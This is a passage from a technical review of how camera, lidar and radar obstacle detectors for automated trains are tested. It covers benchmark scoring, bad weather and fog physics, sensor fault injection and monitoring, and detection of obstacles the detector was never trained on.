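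A tester can't tell from this work how much worse a detector gets in fog or at night, because neither Bätz and colleagues nor Neumaier and colleagues break down their detection scores by weather or light. Darkness makes a large difference to human drivers. In older measurements that Tagiew and colleagues list, drivers typically noticed an object of 2 m² with 30% contrast at more than 750 m by day and at 180 m by night.

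The range of obstacles is also narrow. OSDaR23's 20 classes include animals and drag shoes (metal wedges that staff place on a rail to stop wagons), but not fallen trees or rocks. RAIL-BENCH has only seven classes (trains, signals, signal poles, the masts that carry the overhead line, road vehicles, bicycles and people), so a detector could rank first on it without being tested on trees on the line.

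### RAIL-BENCH and the geographical split

RAIL-BENCH, published in April 2026, is the first benchmark suite for railway perception. A benchmark adds fixed rules to a dataset so that teams can compare their results. Developers get 1,500 images with answers for training and 500 for adjusting their models. The organisers withhold the answers for the remaining 500, and their software scores the detector output that developers upload. The suite also tests how well models detect rails and vegetation, track people from image to image and estimate the train's own motion.

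Bätz and colleagues divided the images geographically, so that no place appears in more than one of the three groups. Otherwise, a model can do well on test images because its training images showed the same masts, buildings and platforms, and people are easy to detect against a familiar background. The division that Tagiew and colleagues suggest for OSDaR23 has this weakness, because eight of its 15 test clips come from a longer sequence that also supplies training clips. For example, two clips from Hamburg-Altona station are in the training group and a third is in the test group.

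A geographical split may be stricter than necessary for a train that will only run on one line. Developers can reasonably train the model on that line, since knowing the route also helps human drivers. They then need test recordings from other days and in other weather. But the results provide little evidence of how the model would perform on any other line.

RAIL-BENCH scores objects at three levels of difficulty:

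- Easy includes objects whose box covers at least 50 × 50 pixels, with less than 25% of the object hidden.
- Moderate lowers the size to 30 × 30 pixels and allows up to 75% of the object to be hidden.
- Hard includes every object, whatever its size and however much of it is hidden.

These sizes correspond to rather short distances. With the camera assumed earlier, which has a focal length of 5,000 pixels, the box around a person three times as tall as wide covers less than 50 × 50 pixels beyond about 98 m and less than 30 × 30 pixels beyond about 164 m. A train decelerating at 0.7 m/s² can stop within these distances from speeds of up to 42 and 54 km/h, respectively. The easy score therefore mostly covers people who are too close for a faster train to stop in time.

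Bätz and colleagues tested two baseline detectors twice, first with general training on everyday photographs and again after further training on RAIL-BENCH images (fine-tuning). The top three rows of the table average AP over all seven classes and over required overlaps of 50 to 95% between the detector's box and the annotator's. In the other rows, the required overlap is 50%.

| AP | YOLO11L, general | YOLO11L, fine-tuned | DINO-DETR, general | DINO-DETR, fine-tuned |
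|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes, easy | 20.4 | 35.1 | 21.6 | 39.6 |
| All classes, moderate | 13.5 | 25.5 | 14.9 | 30.4 |
| All classes, hard | 9.8 | 16.7 | 10.7 | 20.8 |
| People | 45.4 | 58.7 | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Trains | 35.8 | 43.9 | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| Road vehicles | 26.9 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Bicycles | 6.9 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 15.3 |

A third detector, YOLOv8L-World, had no railway training and searched for objects using text descriptions such as "tall pole with overhead wires". It scored 18.7 on easy and 9.2 on hard.

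The best detector's easy score of 39.6 is an average that includes poles and signals, which aren't obstacles, and depends on boxes being far more exact than braking requires, so it doesn't mean that the detector misses 60% of objects. The fall to 20.8 on the hard level is more worrying. Because that level also contains all the easy objects, the score for the small and hidden ones alone is probably well below 20.8. The scoring also leaves out some of the most difficult cases. Annotators could mark an object "ignore" if they were unsure what it was, and draw one box around a distant group of people they couldn't separate. At long range, these are the cases in which a train most needs an early decision.

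Fine-tuning on railway data does not always help. It raised DINO-DETR's score for people by almost 17 points, but Neumaier and colleagues report mixed results for Faster R-CNN, another general detector. On the German R2DATO scenes, it scored 34.5 for people before fine-tuning, 28.1 after fine-tuning on OSDaR23, and 35.6 after fine-tuning on RailGoerl24. The OSDaR23 version did find a few trains, scoring 2.7 against 0 for the general version. The gain of 1.1 points from RailGoerl24 could easily be chance, because the four German scenes contain only 93 annotated people. The project also left the French scenes out of the calculation because their annotators had followed a different scheme, so the scores do not cover raindrops or wet reflections.

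One likely reason for the difference is that RAIL-BENCH's training images are more varied than two and a half minutes of footage from Hamburg. Another is that its training and test images, though taken in different places, come from the same pool of recordings and follow the same annotation rules. To find out how a detector will perform on another railway, developers should also test it on a dataset that someone else recorded.

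### Vegetation between the rails

In RAIL-BENCH's vegetation task, a model labels each pixel as low vegetation such as grass, high vegetation such as trees, or background. The score for a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it, expressed as a percentage. Bätz and colleagues trained one version of the model DeepLabV3+ on RailSem19 and another on RAIL-BENCH. They scored both on whole images and then only on the area between the two rails of a track.

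| Training data | Area scored | Low vegetation | High vegetation | Average with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | whole image | 41.4 | 80.8 | 71.5 |
| RailSem19 | between the rails | 0.1 | 32.9 | 44.1 |
| RAIL-BENCH | whole image | 52.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 |
| RAIL-BENCH | between the rails | 39.9 | 63.1 | 67.6 |

The model trained on RailSem19 scores 41.4 for low vegetation across the whole image but near zero between the rails. This is almost certainly because RailSem19's annotators generally gave plants on the track a track class, so the model learned to classify them as track. Testing on RailSem19's own images would not reveal the problem, because their labels follow the same convention.

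The whole-image score hides the failure because the area between the rails is small. If an image has 100,000 pixels of low vegetation, 2,000 of them between the rails, a model that finds all but those 2,000 scores 98. The average for the area between the rails is also misleading. It is 44.1 even though the vegetation scores are 0.1 and 32.9, so the background must score about 99, and a model gets most of that by recognising bare track.

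The scores between the rails come from only 65 images, so small differences between models mean little, but a gap of 40 points is hard to attribute to chance. Although weeds are not obstacles, the result matters for obstacle detection because a person on the track also takes up very few pixels in a place where a mistake is unusually dangerous. An overall score can hide such mistakes, so testers can report a separate score for the clearance gauge.

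### How many tests a set really contains

Successive frames of a railway video are often nearly identical. In OSDaR23, the vehicle moves 28 cm between frames at its average speed. If a detector misses a person in one frame because a mast hides their legs, it will probably miss them in the next for the same reason. Bätz and colleagues therefore picked their images by hand rather than at fixed intervals, and took more from complex scenes such as stations and level crossings. This makes the test more varied, but the mix of scenes no longer matches normal train operation.

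Statisticians have a rule of thumb for such data. If N frames come in clips of m frames each, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames, where ρ measures how similar the detector's results are within a clip, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. RailGoerl24 has 12,205 frames in 61 clips, or about 200 per clip. With ρ at 0.5, an illustrative value, they are worth about 120 independent frames. Even with ρ at 0.1, the number is only about 580. If every frame in a clip gives the same result, it is 61, one for each clip.

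The formula still gives too favourable a result here because it treats the clips as independent. All 61 come from one site, one day and one camera. If that day's light suited the detector, it made detection easier in every clip.

Annotation counts can be even more misleading. The DB InfraGO set has 7 million annotations, of which 225 are of wheelchairs. With about ten sensors recording ten times a second, a single wheelchair could produce that many in two or three seconds. Testers should therefore count separate encounters with separate people or objects. A safety claim needs many more encounters than any of these sets can supply.

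### Why image scores don't show braking in time

Suppose a train at a steady 100 km/h approaches a person from 1,000 m away. One detector reports the person in every second image from the start. Another reports nothing until the train is 500 m away, then reports the person in every image. Both find the person in half of the images. The train needs 551 m to stop, so with the first detector it can stop hundreds of metres short of the person. With the second, it hits the person at about 30 km/h even if the brakes take hold immediately.

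To tell such detectors apart by their first stable report, testers need recordings of whole approaches with the distance to the obstacle in each frame. RailSem19 and the RAIL-BENCH detection test use single images, which don't show an approach. The clips in OSDaR23 last ten seconds at most. A train at 100 km/h covers 278 m in that time, about half its stopping distance, and the vehicle that recorded the clips was much slower. OSDaR26 has clips of up to 30 seconds, in which a train at 100 km/h would cover 830 m.

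RailGoerl24 could be useful here even though its train is reversing, because a detector that processes each image separately gives the same result whichever way the train is moving. Testers can therefore use the clips to find the distance at which such a detector stops detecting a person. The locomotive had no lidar, so they would first have to work out the distances, perhaps from the laser scan that the team made of part of the site.

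## Tests under bad weather, darkness and sensor damage

Public railway recordings don't include separate scores for fog, snow or darkness, so testers have to produce these conditions themselves. They can alter clean recordings with software, put an obstacle in a fog chamber, smear mud on a lens, or run trains through a winter. To judge the results, they need to know roughly how much each condition degrades each sensor's performance.

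### How far sensors reach in fog

Fog droplets scatter light from an object away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it, so distant objects fade into grey. A common definition of visibility V is the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast with its background remains. In uniform fog, every metre removes the same share, so the contrast that remains at distance Z is

exp(−3Z/V),

where 3 is the rounded logarithm of 20. With a visibility of 1,000 m, 22% of the contrast remains at 500 m and 1.5% at 1,400 m. Suppose a person is 100 grey levels darker than the background in clear air, on a camera that distinguishes 256 levels. At 500 m the difference is 22 levels. At 1,400 m it is 1.5 levels, which the camera's own noise can easily hide.

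A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the remaining share of the echo is exp(−6Z/V), or 5% at 500 m with the same visibility. Even in clear air, the echo from an object wider than the laser beam weakens with the square of the distance. If a lidar can only just detect an object at 500 m in clear air, its range in fog is the distance Z for which Z × exp(3Z/V) = 500 m. The table lists these ranges alongside the stopping distances used earlier.

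| Visibility | Contrast left at 88 m (40 km/h) | Contrast left at 551 m (100 km/h) | Contrast left at 1,410 m (160 km/h) | Lidar range | Highest speed for stopping within lidar range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 77% | 19% | 1.5% | 242 m | 66 km/h |
| 500 m | 59% | 4% | 0.02% | 175 m | 56 km/h |
| 200 m | 27% | 0.03% | practically none | 104 m | 43 km/h |
| 100 m | 7% | practically none | practically none | 67 m | 35 km/h |

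Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 m, so even the thinnest fog removes almost all the contrast that a train at 160 km/h depends on. A train in a yard can continue at 40 km/h until visibility falls well below 200 m.

These figures are approximate. The camera formula assumes daylight. At night, the train's headlights light up the fog directly in front of the camera, and their light travels to the object and back, so the loss is closer to that of a lidar. The lidar formula assumes that fog weakens infrared laser light as much as visible light. It also leaves out echoes from the droplets, which can look like an obstacle close to the train.

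Some researchers have tested lidars in artificial rain and fog by counting the points that return from a target. *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for LiDAR Point Cloud Rail-Obstacle Detection in Complex Weather* (2024), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cites several such experiments, including one with a target 0.6 m square. Fog chambers are much shorter than a main-line stopping distance, but they can partly reproduce long-range camera tests because contrast depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility. A person 50 m away in 100 m visibility has the same contrast as one 500 m away in 1,000 m visibility. The nearer person looks ten times as tall, so the tester needs a figure 17 cm high or a lens with a tenth of the focal length to match the size. This scaling doesn't work for lidar, because the echo from 50 m is a hundred times stronger than the echo from 500 m before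 the fog weakens either.

### Rain, snow, darkness and glare

In *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, published in February 2026, Chenyang Yan and Mats Bengtsson of KTH in Stockholm compare the sensors that railways use at level crossings. They rate each one's robustness to the environment:

| Sensor | Rating | Main weakness or strength |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | low | glare, rain and fog |
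| Stereo camera (two lenses, to measure distance) | medium | fog and rain |
| Thermal or night-vision camera | medium to high | works in darkness and fog, but shows less detail |
| Lidar | medium | rain and dense fog |
| Radar | very high | penetrates fog, rain and dust, but is coarse |
| Inductive loop in the track | high | unaffected by weather, but detects only metal |

The ratings are judgements rather than measured error rates. They also don't quite match the text, where Yan and Bengtsson call radar moderately resilient to weather and lidar highly susceptible to it.

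Fog reduces the contrast of every camera image in much the same way. Falling rain and snow smear or hide different edges from one moment to the next, so a detector that combines several images should cope with them better than with fog. Raindrops on the lens blur part of the image for much longer, and ice can block the camera's view completely.

In darkness, a camera needs lamps or a longer exposure. Light from the headlights weakens with the square of the distance, so an object at 1,000 m receives a hundredth of the light that reaches one at 100 m. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the image. If vibration turns a camera with a focal length of 5,000 pixels by one degree per second, a 20-millisecond exposure blurs distant objects by 1.7 pixels, and a person at 1,000 m is only 8.5 pixels tall. Yan and Bengtsson suggest lamps that switch on as a train approaches, which is practical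 at a crossing but hardly practical along a whole line. Thermal cameras need no light, but a rock at the same temperature as the ballast is almost invisible to them, and a person may be almost invisible on a hot afternoon.

Glare overloads the camera's pixels, so they record plain white. A low sun can cause this for minutes, while at a tunnel exit it lasts only until the camera adjusts. If the adjustment takes one second, a train at 160 km/h travels 44 m in that time.

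Rain and snow weaken the echoes a lidar receives from real objects and add false ones. Developers use filters to remove the false points, but these can also remove real obstacles. One type of filter deletes points with few neighbours, which works for scattered snowflakes but not for the dense clusters of points that rain and fog produce. Another deletes weak echoes, including those from dark or glassy objects. Testers should therefore measure the miss rate with the filter on.

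Filters also can't correct changes in the surfaces. The Chinese researchers found that these changes caused most of the confusion in their own railway recordings in rain and snow. A wet rail acts like a mirror, returning a strong echo where the laser hits it head-on and none at shallow angles, so part of the rail disappears from the point cloud. These surface changes mainly cause more false alarms. The researchers trained a lidar model using camera images, and it scored 87.38% on a dataset that included rain and snow. This score is the average overlap between the model's labels and the annotators' across all classes, so it doesn't measure how often a train would brake unnecessarily.

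Radar copes best with fog because its waves are much longer than the droplets are wide. Raindrops are closer in size to the waves of a millimetre-wave radar and affect it more. In the survey's model, the strength of an echo from distance r is proportional to

exp(−2γr) / r⁴,

where γ is the loss per metre of rain. Suppose heavy rain reduces the echo from 500 m to a tenth. That is still a smaller loss than the effect of distance alone between 250 m and 500 m, which reduces the echo to a sixteenth. Rain also produces echoes of its own. The ratio of the object's echo to the rain's falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, and rises fourfold when the radar beam is half as wide.

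Radar's main drawback is its coarse resolution. Yan and Bengtsson warn that it can miss rocks, baskets and even children. In a railway field test they cite, radar found more objects than cameras, especially at long range, but merged objects that stood close together. They consider this a minor problem because the merged echo still raises an alarm. It could be more serious if the detection system ignores known fixed objects, because the system might treat the echo of a person next to a mast as part of the mast.

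Detecting obstacles is also easier from a crossing than from a train, because a fixed sensor's readings can be compared with those from the empty crossing, while a train's view changes as it moves. The survey's ratings are therefore more useful for comparing sensors than for predicting their performance on a moving train.

### Raising the severity until the detector fails

A test set with light fog and heavy fog shows how often a detector fails at those two levels but not where the failures begin. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, propose a way to find that point and try it on road images. The steps are:

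1. Run the detector on a clean image and record the class and position of the object it recognises best.
2. Add an effect such as fog at 2.5% of its full strength and run the detector again.
3. Count the result as unchanged if the class is the same and the old and new boxes overlap enough.
4. Raise the strength by 2.5% at a time until the result changes. That strength is the first failure coefficient of the image.
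5. Average the coefficients over all images.

The tests used 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from a public set of everyday photographs. The table shows how strong each effect was, on average, when each detector first failed, as a percentage of the effect's full strength. A score of 100 means the effect never changed the result.

| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
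|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Rain | 62.1 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Snow | 36.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| Shadow | 51.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 10.4 |
| Sun flare | 84.4 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Brightening | 100.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Darkening | 98.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Average | 71.9 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 39.6 |

Faster R-CNN tolerated more of every effect than the other models, and the newer YOLO model was hardly more robust than the older one. The method works best for comparisons like this and is less convincing as a way to set safety limits. Pettersen and Zhu interpret Faster R-CNN's fog score of 70% as the strength above which relying on it is dangerous. But the standard deviation is 18 points, so if the coefficients are roughly normally distributed, about one image in six fails below 52%. Pettersen and Zhu accept that a limit may have to account for this spread.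 A railway would want to know the strength at which the first few images in a thousand fail, but a sample of 100 is too small to show that.

Some of the scores also depend on the software that draws the weather. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors drops sharply at the first 2.5% step and then partly recovers, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the software. Because a detector that fails at one strength may succeed at a higher one, a tester can't reliably find its limit by repeatedly halving the range of strengths, which would take about six runs per image instead of up to 40.

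Pettersen and Zhu conclude from the high scores on darkened images that the detectors can work at night. This seems premature, because the software only dims a daylight picture. A real night image also has noise, blur from long exposure and lamps that shine into the lens.

Railway testers would need to adapt the method to follow every labelled obstacle, not just the one the detector recognises best, and compare the result with the annotation. The test would then also count people the detector misses in the clean image. The best-recognised object is probably large and nearby, while braking in time depends on detecting faint objects far ahead.

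Second, they need to express strength in physical units, as Pettersen and Zhu themselves recommend. For fog, the contrast formula makes this possible wherever the distance to each part of the scene is known, for example from lidar. The new brightness of a pixel is

old brightness × t + fog brightness × (1 − t), with t = exp(−3Z/V).

For example, a person with a brightness of 60 stands against a background of 160, both 500 m away. Fog with a brightness of 200 and a visibility of 1,000 m changes the person to 169 and the background to 191, so the difference shrinks from 100 to 22. A tester could report, for instance, that the detector starts to miss a person at 500 m when visibility falls below 800 m. An operator can write such a limit into the ODD if the artificial fog is realistic enough.

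### Training on simulated weather

Developers often add the same kinds of artificial weather to training images. Pettersen and Zhu tested the effect on detectors that find cones for a driverless racing car. After training with seven simulated effects, the average first failure rose from 83.9% to 89.6%, and for sun flare it rose from 65% to 92.5%. Further rounds of training brought no more improvement, and in snow the best retrained model reached only 69.7%, down from 72.4% before retraining. The first round also added pictures of orange cones, so the weather images may not account for all of the gain. Training and testing used simulated versions of the same seven effects, so the gain could be smaller in real weather.

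The railway evidence is even less clear. *RailSafeNet* (Valach and Gruber, 2025) describes a system that warns tram drivers about people and vehicles near the track. One model outlines the rails and a second detects objects. The system then uses the distance between the rails, 1,435 mm, to convert pixels into metres and calculate each object's distance from the track. In a test with a stationary tram in a depot, the distance estimates were off by at most 3 to 4 cm.

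Valach and Gruber tried three levels of image alteration when training the rail model. The highest level added rain, fog, snow, sun flare and noise to milder changes such as rotation and blur. Their best model reached an overlap score of 0.65, compared with 0.56 to 0.58 for models trained on unaltered images.

The best model's result doesn't show that the simulated weather helped, because that model also had only 11 classes to distinguish instead of 21, and software removed small errors from its output. When Valach and Gruber trained a model with altered images on all 21 classes, it scored 0.563 before this clean-up and 0.598 after it. They report no separate test in bad weather, so we don't know how the system would perform in snow. Snow could be a particular problem because it can cover the rails the system uses for measurement.

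### Worst-case changes and natural ones

An adversarial attack, unlike bad weather, is designed to fool the detector, and it searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the output. Pettersen and Zhu's method borrows from research on these attacks, since both measure how far an image can change before the output changes. But they point out that adversarial images typically don't resemble bad weather.

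The certificate described earlier guarantees the same output for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < c, whether an attacker or nature causes the change. The size ‖δ‖ is often the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe two ways to guarantee that small changes to an image will not change a model's decision. In randomised smoothing, the system runs the model on many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote. A clearer majority means the guarantee covers larger changes. The guarantee is only probabilistic, and the method takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 copies of each image and ten images a second, the model would have to run 10,000 times a second. The second way is to build a network whose output can change by at most K times the change in the input. If the score for "person" is 0.5 above the detection threshold and K is 1,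 no input change smaller than 0.5 can push the score below the threshold.

This guarantee is of little use for snow. For an image of one million pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a certificate of 1 (an illustrative value) covers changes of just under 0.001 to every pixel, which are far too small to see. If snowflakes cover 1,000 pixels, or 0.1% of the image, and change each by 0.5, the Euclidean size of the change is √(1,000 × 0.25), or about 16. Even very light snow is therefore far outside the guarantee, though the detector may well cope with it.

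A graded weather test covers much larger changes than a certificate does, though only of one kind. It matters more for trains because fog and snow are certain to occur. Certificates may still be useful during operation. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest that when the certificate for an image is too small, a system could switch to a slower, more thorough method or call in a person.

### Dirt, vibration and faulty clocks

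Bad weather also damages sensors or makes them dirty, and the effects can outlast the weather. *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery Methods for Perception Systems* (2026), a review from TU Dresden, covers such faults in automated trains. The four tasks in its title are detecting a fault, finding the faulty component, determining the fault's type and severity, and restoring the function or limiting the damage. The review draws on experience with cars to link weather to sensor faults. Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber (2020) surveyed the same four tasks for road vehicles in *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors*.

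Engineers test how a system handles sensor faults by introducing them deliberately, which is called fault injection. They take a recording with known obstacles, add a fault at a chosen moment and severity, and compare the system's response with its response to the intact recording. They can also create faults physically, for example by spraying mud on the glass or loosening a camera mount. Simulating faults in software is cheaper and lets engineers repeat exactly the same fault on many scenes, but they still need a few physical tests to check that the simulated faults resemble real ones. The table gives four examples, assuming ten images a second and, where the train's movement matters, a speed of 160 km/h.

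| Fault | How to inject it | Effect | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt or ice on the lens | blur or cover part of the image | can hide the whole track ahead beyond a certain distance | a region that stays blurred as the train moves |
| Camera turned by 0.1 degrees | rotate the image | objects at 500 m appear 0.9 m to the side | rails in the image no longer match lidar or map |
| Lost or frozen images | drop or repeat images | the train travels 4.4 m per missing image | image counter, or identical images in a row |
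| Clocks 0.1 seconds apart | shift the time stamps | camera and lidar disagree by 1.1 m at 500 m on a curve of 2,000 m radius | steady disagreement whenever the train turns |

Small camera faults can cause serious detection errors. At 1,000 m the two rails are only about 7 pixels apart in the image, so a drop of water in the wrong place can hide everything a fast train most needs to detect, even when 99% of the image is sharp. Turning a camera by a tenth of a degree can make someone standing safely beside the line appear to be on it, or the reverse. A frozen image is especially dangerous because it looks normal, and if it shows a clear track, the detector keeps reporting that the track is clear.

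*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) notes that a fault early in the processing chain affects all later steps. Yan and Bengtsson write that when a single network merges raw data from several sensors, one degraded sensor can reduce the whole network's performance. Testers should therefore degrade one sensor at a time. If covering the camera makes the system miss a person whom the lidar shows clearly, the network depends too much on the camera.

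### Testing the monitor

GoA4 trains run without staff on board, so a second piece of software, the monitor, has to detect problems such as a dirty lens. For the AutomatedTrain project, TU Dresden (2023) planned to estimate the condition of each lidar, radar and camera and use these estimates to judge whether the system as a whole can still function. If it can't, the train might slow down or have a sensor cleaned at the next station.

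Many monitors detect faults by comparing sensors. If the camera and lidar disagree, one of them is probably wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With radar as a third sensor, the one that disagrees with the other two is probably at fault. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) turns this reasoning into a general method for self-driving cars. Algorithms use a graph of components and consistency checks to infer which components have probably failed. Comparison helps much less when fog degrades all the sensors together.

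The robot study also uses the robot's own movements to make faults easier to detect. A train can do less of this because it can't swerve to check its camera, but it has a detailed map of its route. If the map shows a mast 600 m ahead and the camera doesn't detect it, the camera's range is probably less than 600 m. The train could repeat this check all along the line, and it would work for fog as well as dirt. A mast is larger than a person, though, so passing the check doesn't prove that the camera would detect someone at the same distance.

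A monitor makes mistakes of its own, and testers have to measure them separately from the detector's. Each run with an injected fault has one of four outcomes:

| | Monitor reports the fault | Monitor reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Detector still reports the obstacle in time | the train slows down as a precaution | no harm in this run |
| Detector misses the obstacle | the fallback has to prevent a collision | nothing prevents a collision |

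The monitor's most important miss rate is the share of bottom-row cases in which it reports nothing. A monitor that detects 99% of all injected faults could still do badly on this measure if it misses small drops in the centre of the lens.

Testers count the monitor's false alarms by running it on intact recordings. Suppose it checks the sensors once a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, or about once every 28 hours of operation. A fleet of 226 trains, the number ordered for the Copenhagen S-Bane, would then have about 146 false alarms a day if each train ran 18 hours a day. Operators would soon be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

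Tests should also cover the whole sequence from a sensor fault to the train reaching a lower speed, because a monitor and a fallback that each pass their own test can still be too slow together. Suppose a train is travelling at 160 km/h and its long-range camera fails just after the next 1,410 m has been checked and found clear. If the monitor takes five seconds to detect the fault, the train travels 222 m before it starts braking and another 1,323 m while it slows to 40 km/h at 0.7 m/s². It therefore depends on its lidar for the last 135 m of braking, which lie beyond the checked stretch.

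Fallbacks delay operations, so the Dresden review concentrates on what a train should report while running, such as a limited function, the loss of a backup or a need for maintenance. It favours predicting faults before they happen, because unplanned repairs disrupt service and maintenance at fixed intervals is inefficient. The long-term aim is a system that keeps working after a fault. Yan and Bengtsson mention heated lenses and covers, which prevent some faults. If these are fitted, testers need to check how quickly the heater clears ice at the lowest temperature in the ODD.

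### Trials in real weather

Trials on working railways could show whether all these measures are enough, but the suppliers' published accounts contain few figures. According to Siemens Mobility's *Perception systems for railways*, the company is running extensive field tests during daily operation in rain, fog, snow and varying light. The tests cover a lidar system that watches the track along station platforms and an on-board system with cameras, lidar and radar. Both systems store raw sensor data as well as detections, so Siemens should be able to calculate error rates for each type of weather. Its account does not give the tests' duration, the miss rate or the number of false alarms.

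Good results from the platform system might not carry over to trains, because its sensors overlap and are close to the track they watch. When visibility is 200 m, a lidar still receives 22% of the echo from an object 50 m away, but less than 0.1% of the echo from one 250 m away.

Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain environment sensor system* lists changing weather and large temperature fluctuations among the challenges for the project's sensors. The project's handbook and Siemens' announcement give no results for rain or darkness. The Chinese lidar study publishes a result that includes real rain and snow, but the score is for labelled points rather than for obstacles reported in time.

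A useful trial report would give the number of approaches to known obstacles in each class of weather, with measured visibility or rainfall, and the distance at which the detector first reported each obstacle steadily. It would also give the false alarms per hour and the time the train spent at reduced speed. Leaving out the time at reduced speed can make the results look better than they were. For example, if the monitor stops the train whenever snow gets heavy, the detector will have an excellent record in snow because it was rarely tested in heavy snow.

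## Tests with objects the detector was never trained on

Trains sometimes encounter objects that were missing from the detector's training data, such as a boulder, a fallen tree or a sofa. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution. To test a detector on such objects, testers leave some out of training and then check whether the detector reports them.

A detector trained on named classes can miss a boulder in plain view because training can teach it to treat rocks as background. Annotators draw boxes around people, cars and trains, and the training procedure penalises every report outside a box, including any report of a rock. On the train, the detector gives each region of the image a score for each class. A boulder might get 0.04 for "person" and 0.03 for "car". Both are far below a threshold of 0.5, so the detector returns the same empty list as for clear track.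 Lowering the threshold hardly helps if the ballast gets similar scores. A fallen tree is no easier to detect, because the training images are full of trees that aren't obstacles.

*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026) reviews 68 studies of railway faults and hazards and reports that classifiers are accurate on the types they were trained on but fail on new ones. To detect unfamiliar objects, developers can train a model on artificial "unknown" objects, train one to recognise empty track, check the clearance gauge for anything solid, or use a general vision-language model.

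### Inventing unfamiliar obstacles

Since no training set can include every obstacle, Guo and Rambach (2025), in *SynRailObs*, tried inventing some. They took 10,000 frames of clear track from online videos of trains in five countries and added obstacles in four steps:

1. They collected people, animals, vehicles and rocks from public image sets and generated rarer ones, such as maintenance workers, with the image generator Stable Diffusion.
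2. They drew random polygons and filled them with random textures, to stand in for objects that nobody had thought of.
3. Software outlined the track, picked a random point on it and pasted an obstacle there, at a size that depended on its position in the image.
4. A second program adjusted the obstacle's colours and brightness to match the background.

Guo and Rambach then tested detectors on real obstacles at an 80 m site in Chengdu, using machines to produce rain and smog. The table gives AP for RE-DETR, the best of their detectors.

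| What varied | AP |
|---|---|
| Track | without ballast 65.3, with ballast 66.7 |
| Distance | 0–15 m 74.2, 15–30 m 70.7, 30–45 m 64.7, 45–60 m 59.4, 60–75 m 48.1 |
| Conditions | normal 63.7, rain 53.9, fog 46.8, darkness 34.1 |
| Objects absent from training | parcel 68.6, steel board 65.8, white cube 64.7, green cube 63.3, branch 48.4 |

Detection depended heavily on distance but hardly at all on the type of track. The tests end at 75 m, and a train braking at 0.7 m/s² can stop within that distance only from 37 km/h or less. Obstacles 70 m away were smaller than 20 pixels, so a longer lens would probably extend the detection range.

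Guo and Rambach call the results in fog and darkness unacceptable for safety-critical use and suspect that the training images contain too few such scenes. They also list low light, rainstorms and overexposure as gaps in their background images, and say the pasted obstacles still have visible flaws in shadows, lighting and scale.

The results for unfamiliar objects are more encouraging. The detector did about as well on parcels, boards and cubes as on obstacles overall. It labelled some of them as rocks, which wouldn't matter for braking. It's less clear that the invented objects are the reason it did well. Adding random textures raised the overall score only from 58.3 to 58.7, while matching the colours raised it to 62.1. But these scores cover all obstacles together, so the textures may have helped more with unfamiliar ones.

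Guo and Rambach also report that their detectors classified 92.7 to 97.2% of events correctly. Each event is a 15-second video, classified by a majority vote over ten frames per second. A detector could therefore miss an obstacle for seven seconds, in which a train at 40 km/h travels 78 m, and the event would still count as correct. Guo and Rambach don't report the false-alarm rate or the share of videos without an obstacle. If 90% of the videos contained an obstacle, a detector that always raised the alarm would score 90%.

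### Learning what empty track looks like

Developers can also train a model only on images of clear track and treat anything it doesn't recognise as a possible obstacle, an approach called anomaly detection. Early versions, such as the one in *Intelligent Railway Foreign Object Detection* (2021), used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. A network that has only learned to rebuild clear track should rebuild an obstacle badly, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt images indicates an obstacle.

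Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, found that autoencoders missed obstacles that were small or similar in colour to the track. They instead trained a small network to classify each pixel as track or not track from a patch only 21 pixels wide. They used 26,810 crops from RailSem19 as examples of track and 1.28 million everyday photographs as examples of "not track". They kept the patch small because a network that sees more of the image can learn that whatever lies between two rails is track, and then label a box there as track too.

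In operation, a map and the train's position show which pixels should be track. If the network classifies some of these as "not track", the system averages the result over neighbouring pixels and applies a threshold. It reports the centre of what remains as the obstacle's position.

Brucker and colleagues tested networks on objects they had never been trained on, using 7,142 railway images with pasted people, animals, vehicles and household objects. A detection counted as correct if its position fell inside the box around the object. A network with a narrow view scored 0.863 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, while a standard network with a wide view scored 0.535. In 93% of cases, the narrow-view network gave a random obstacle pixel a higher anomaly score than a random track pixel. Its main weakness was that it flagged sand between the rails, because its training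 images contained hardly any. A second version generated an obstacle-free copy of the scene and compared it with the original. It handled unusual track better but failed when an obstacle filled much of the view.

The paper sets each method's thresholds to maximize F1. This is a fair way to compare methods, but F1 gives misses and false alarms the same weight, and the paper doesn't report how often the system would raise an alarm on empty track.

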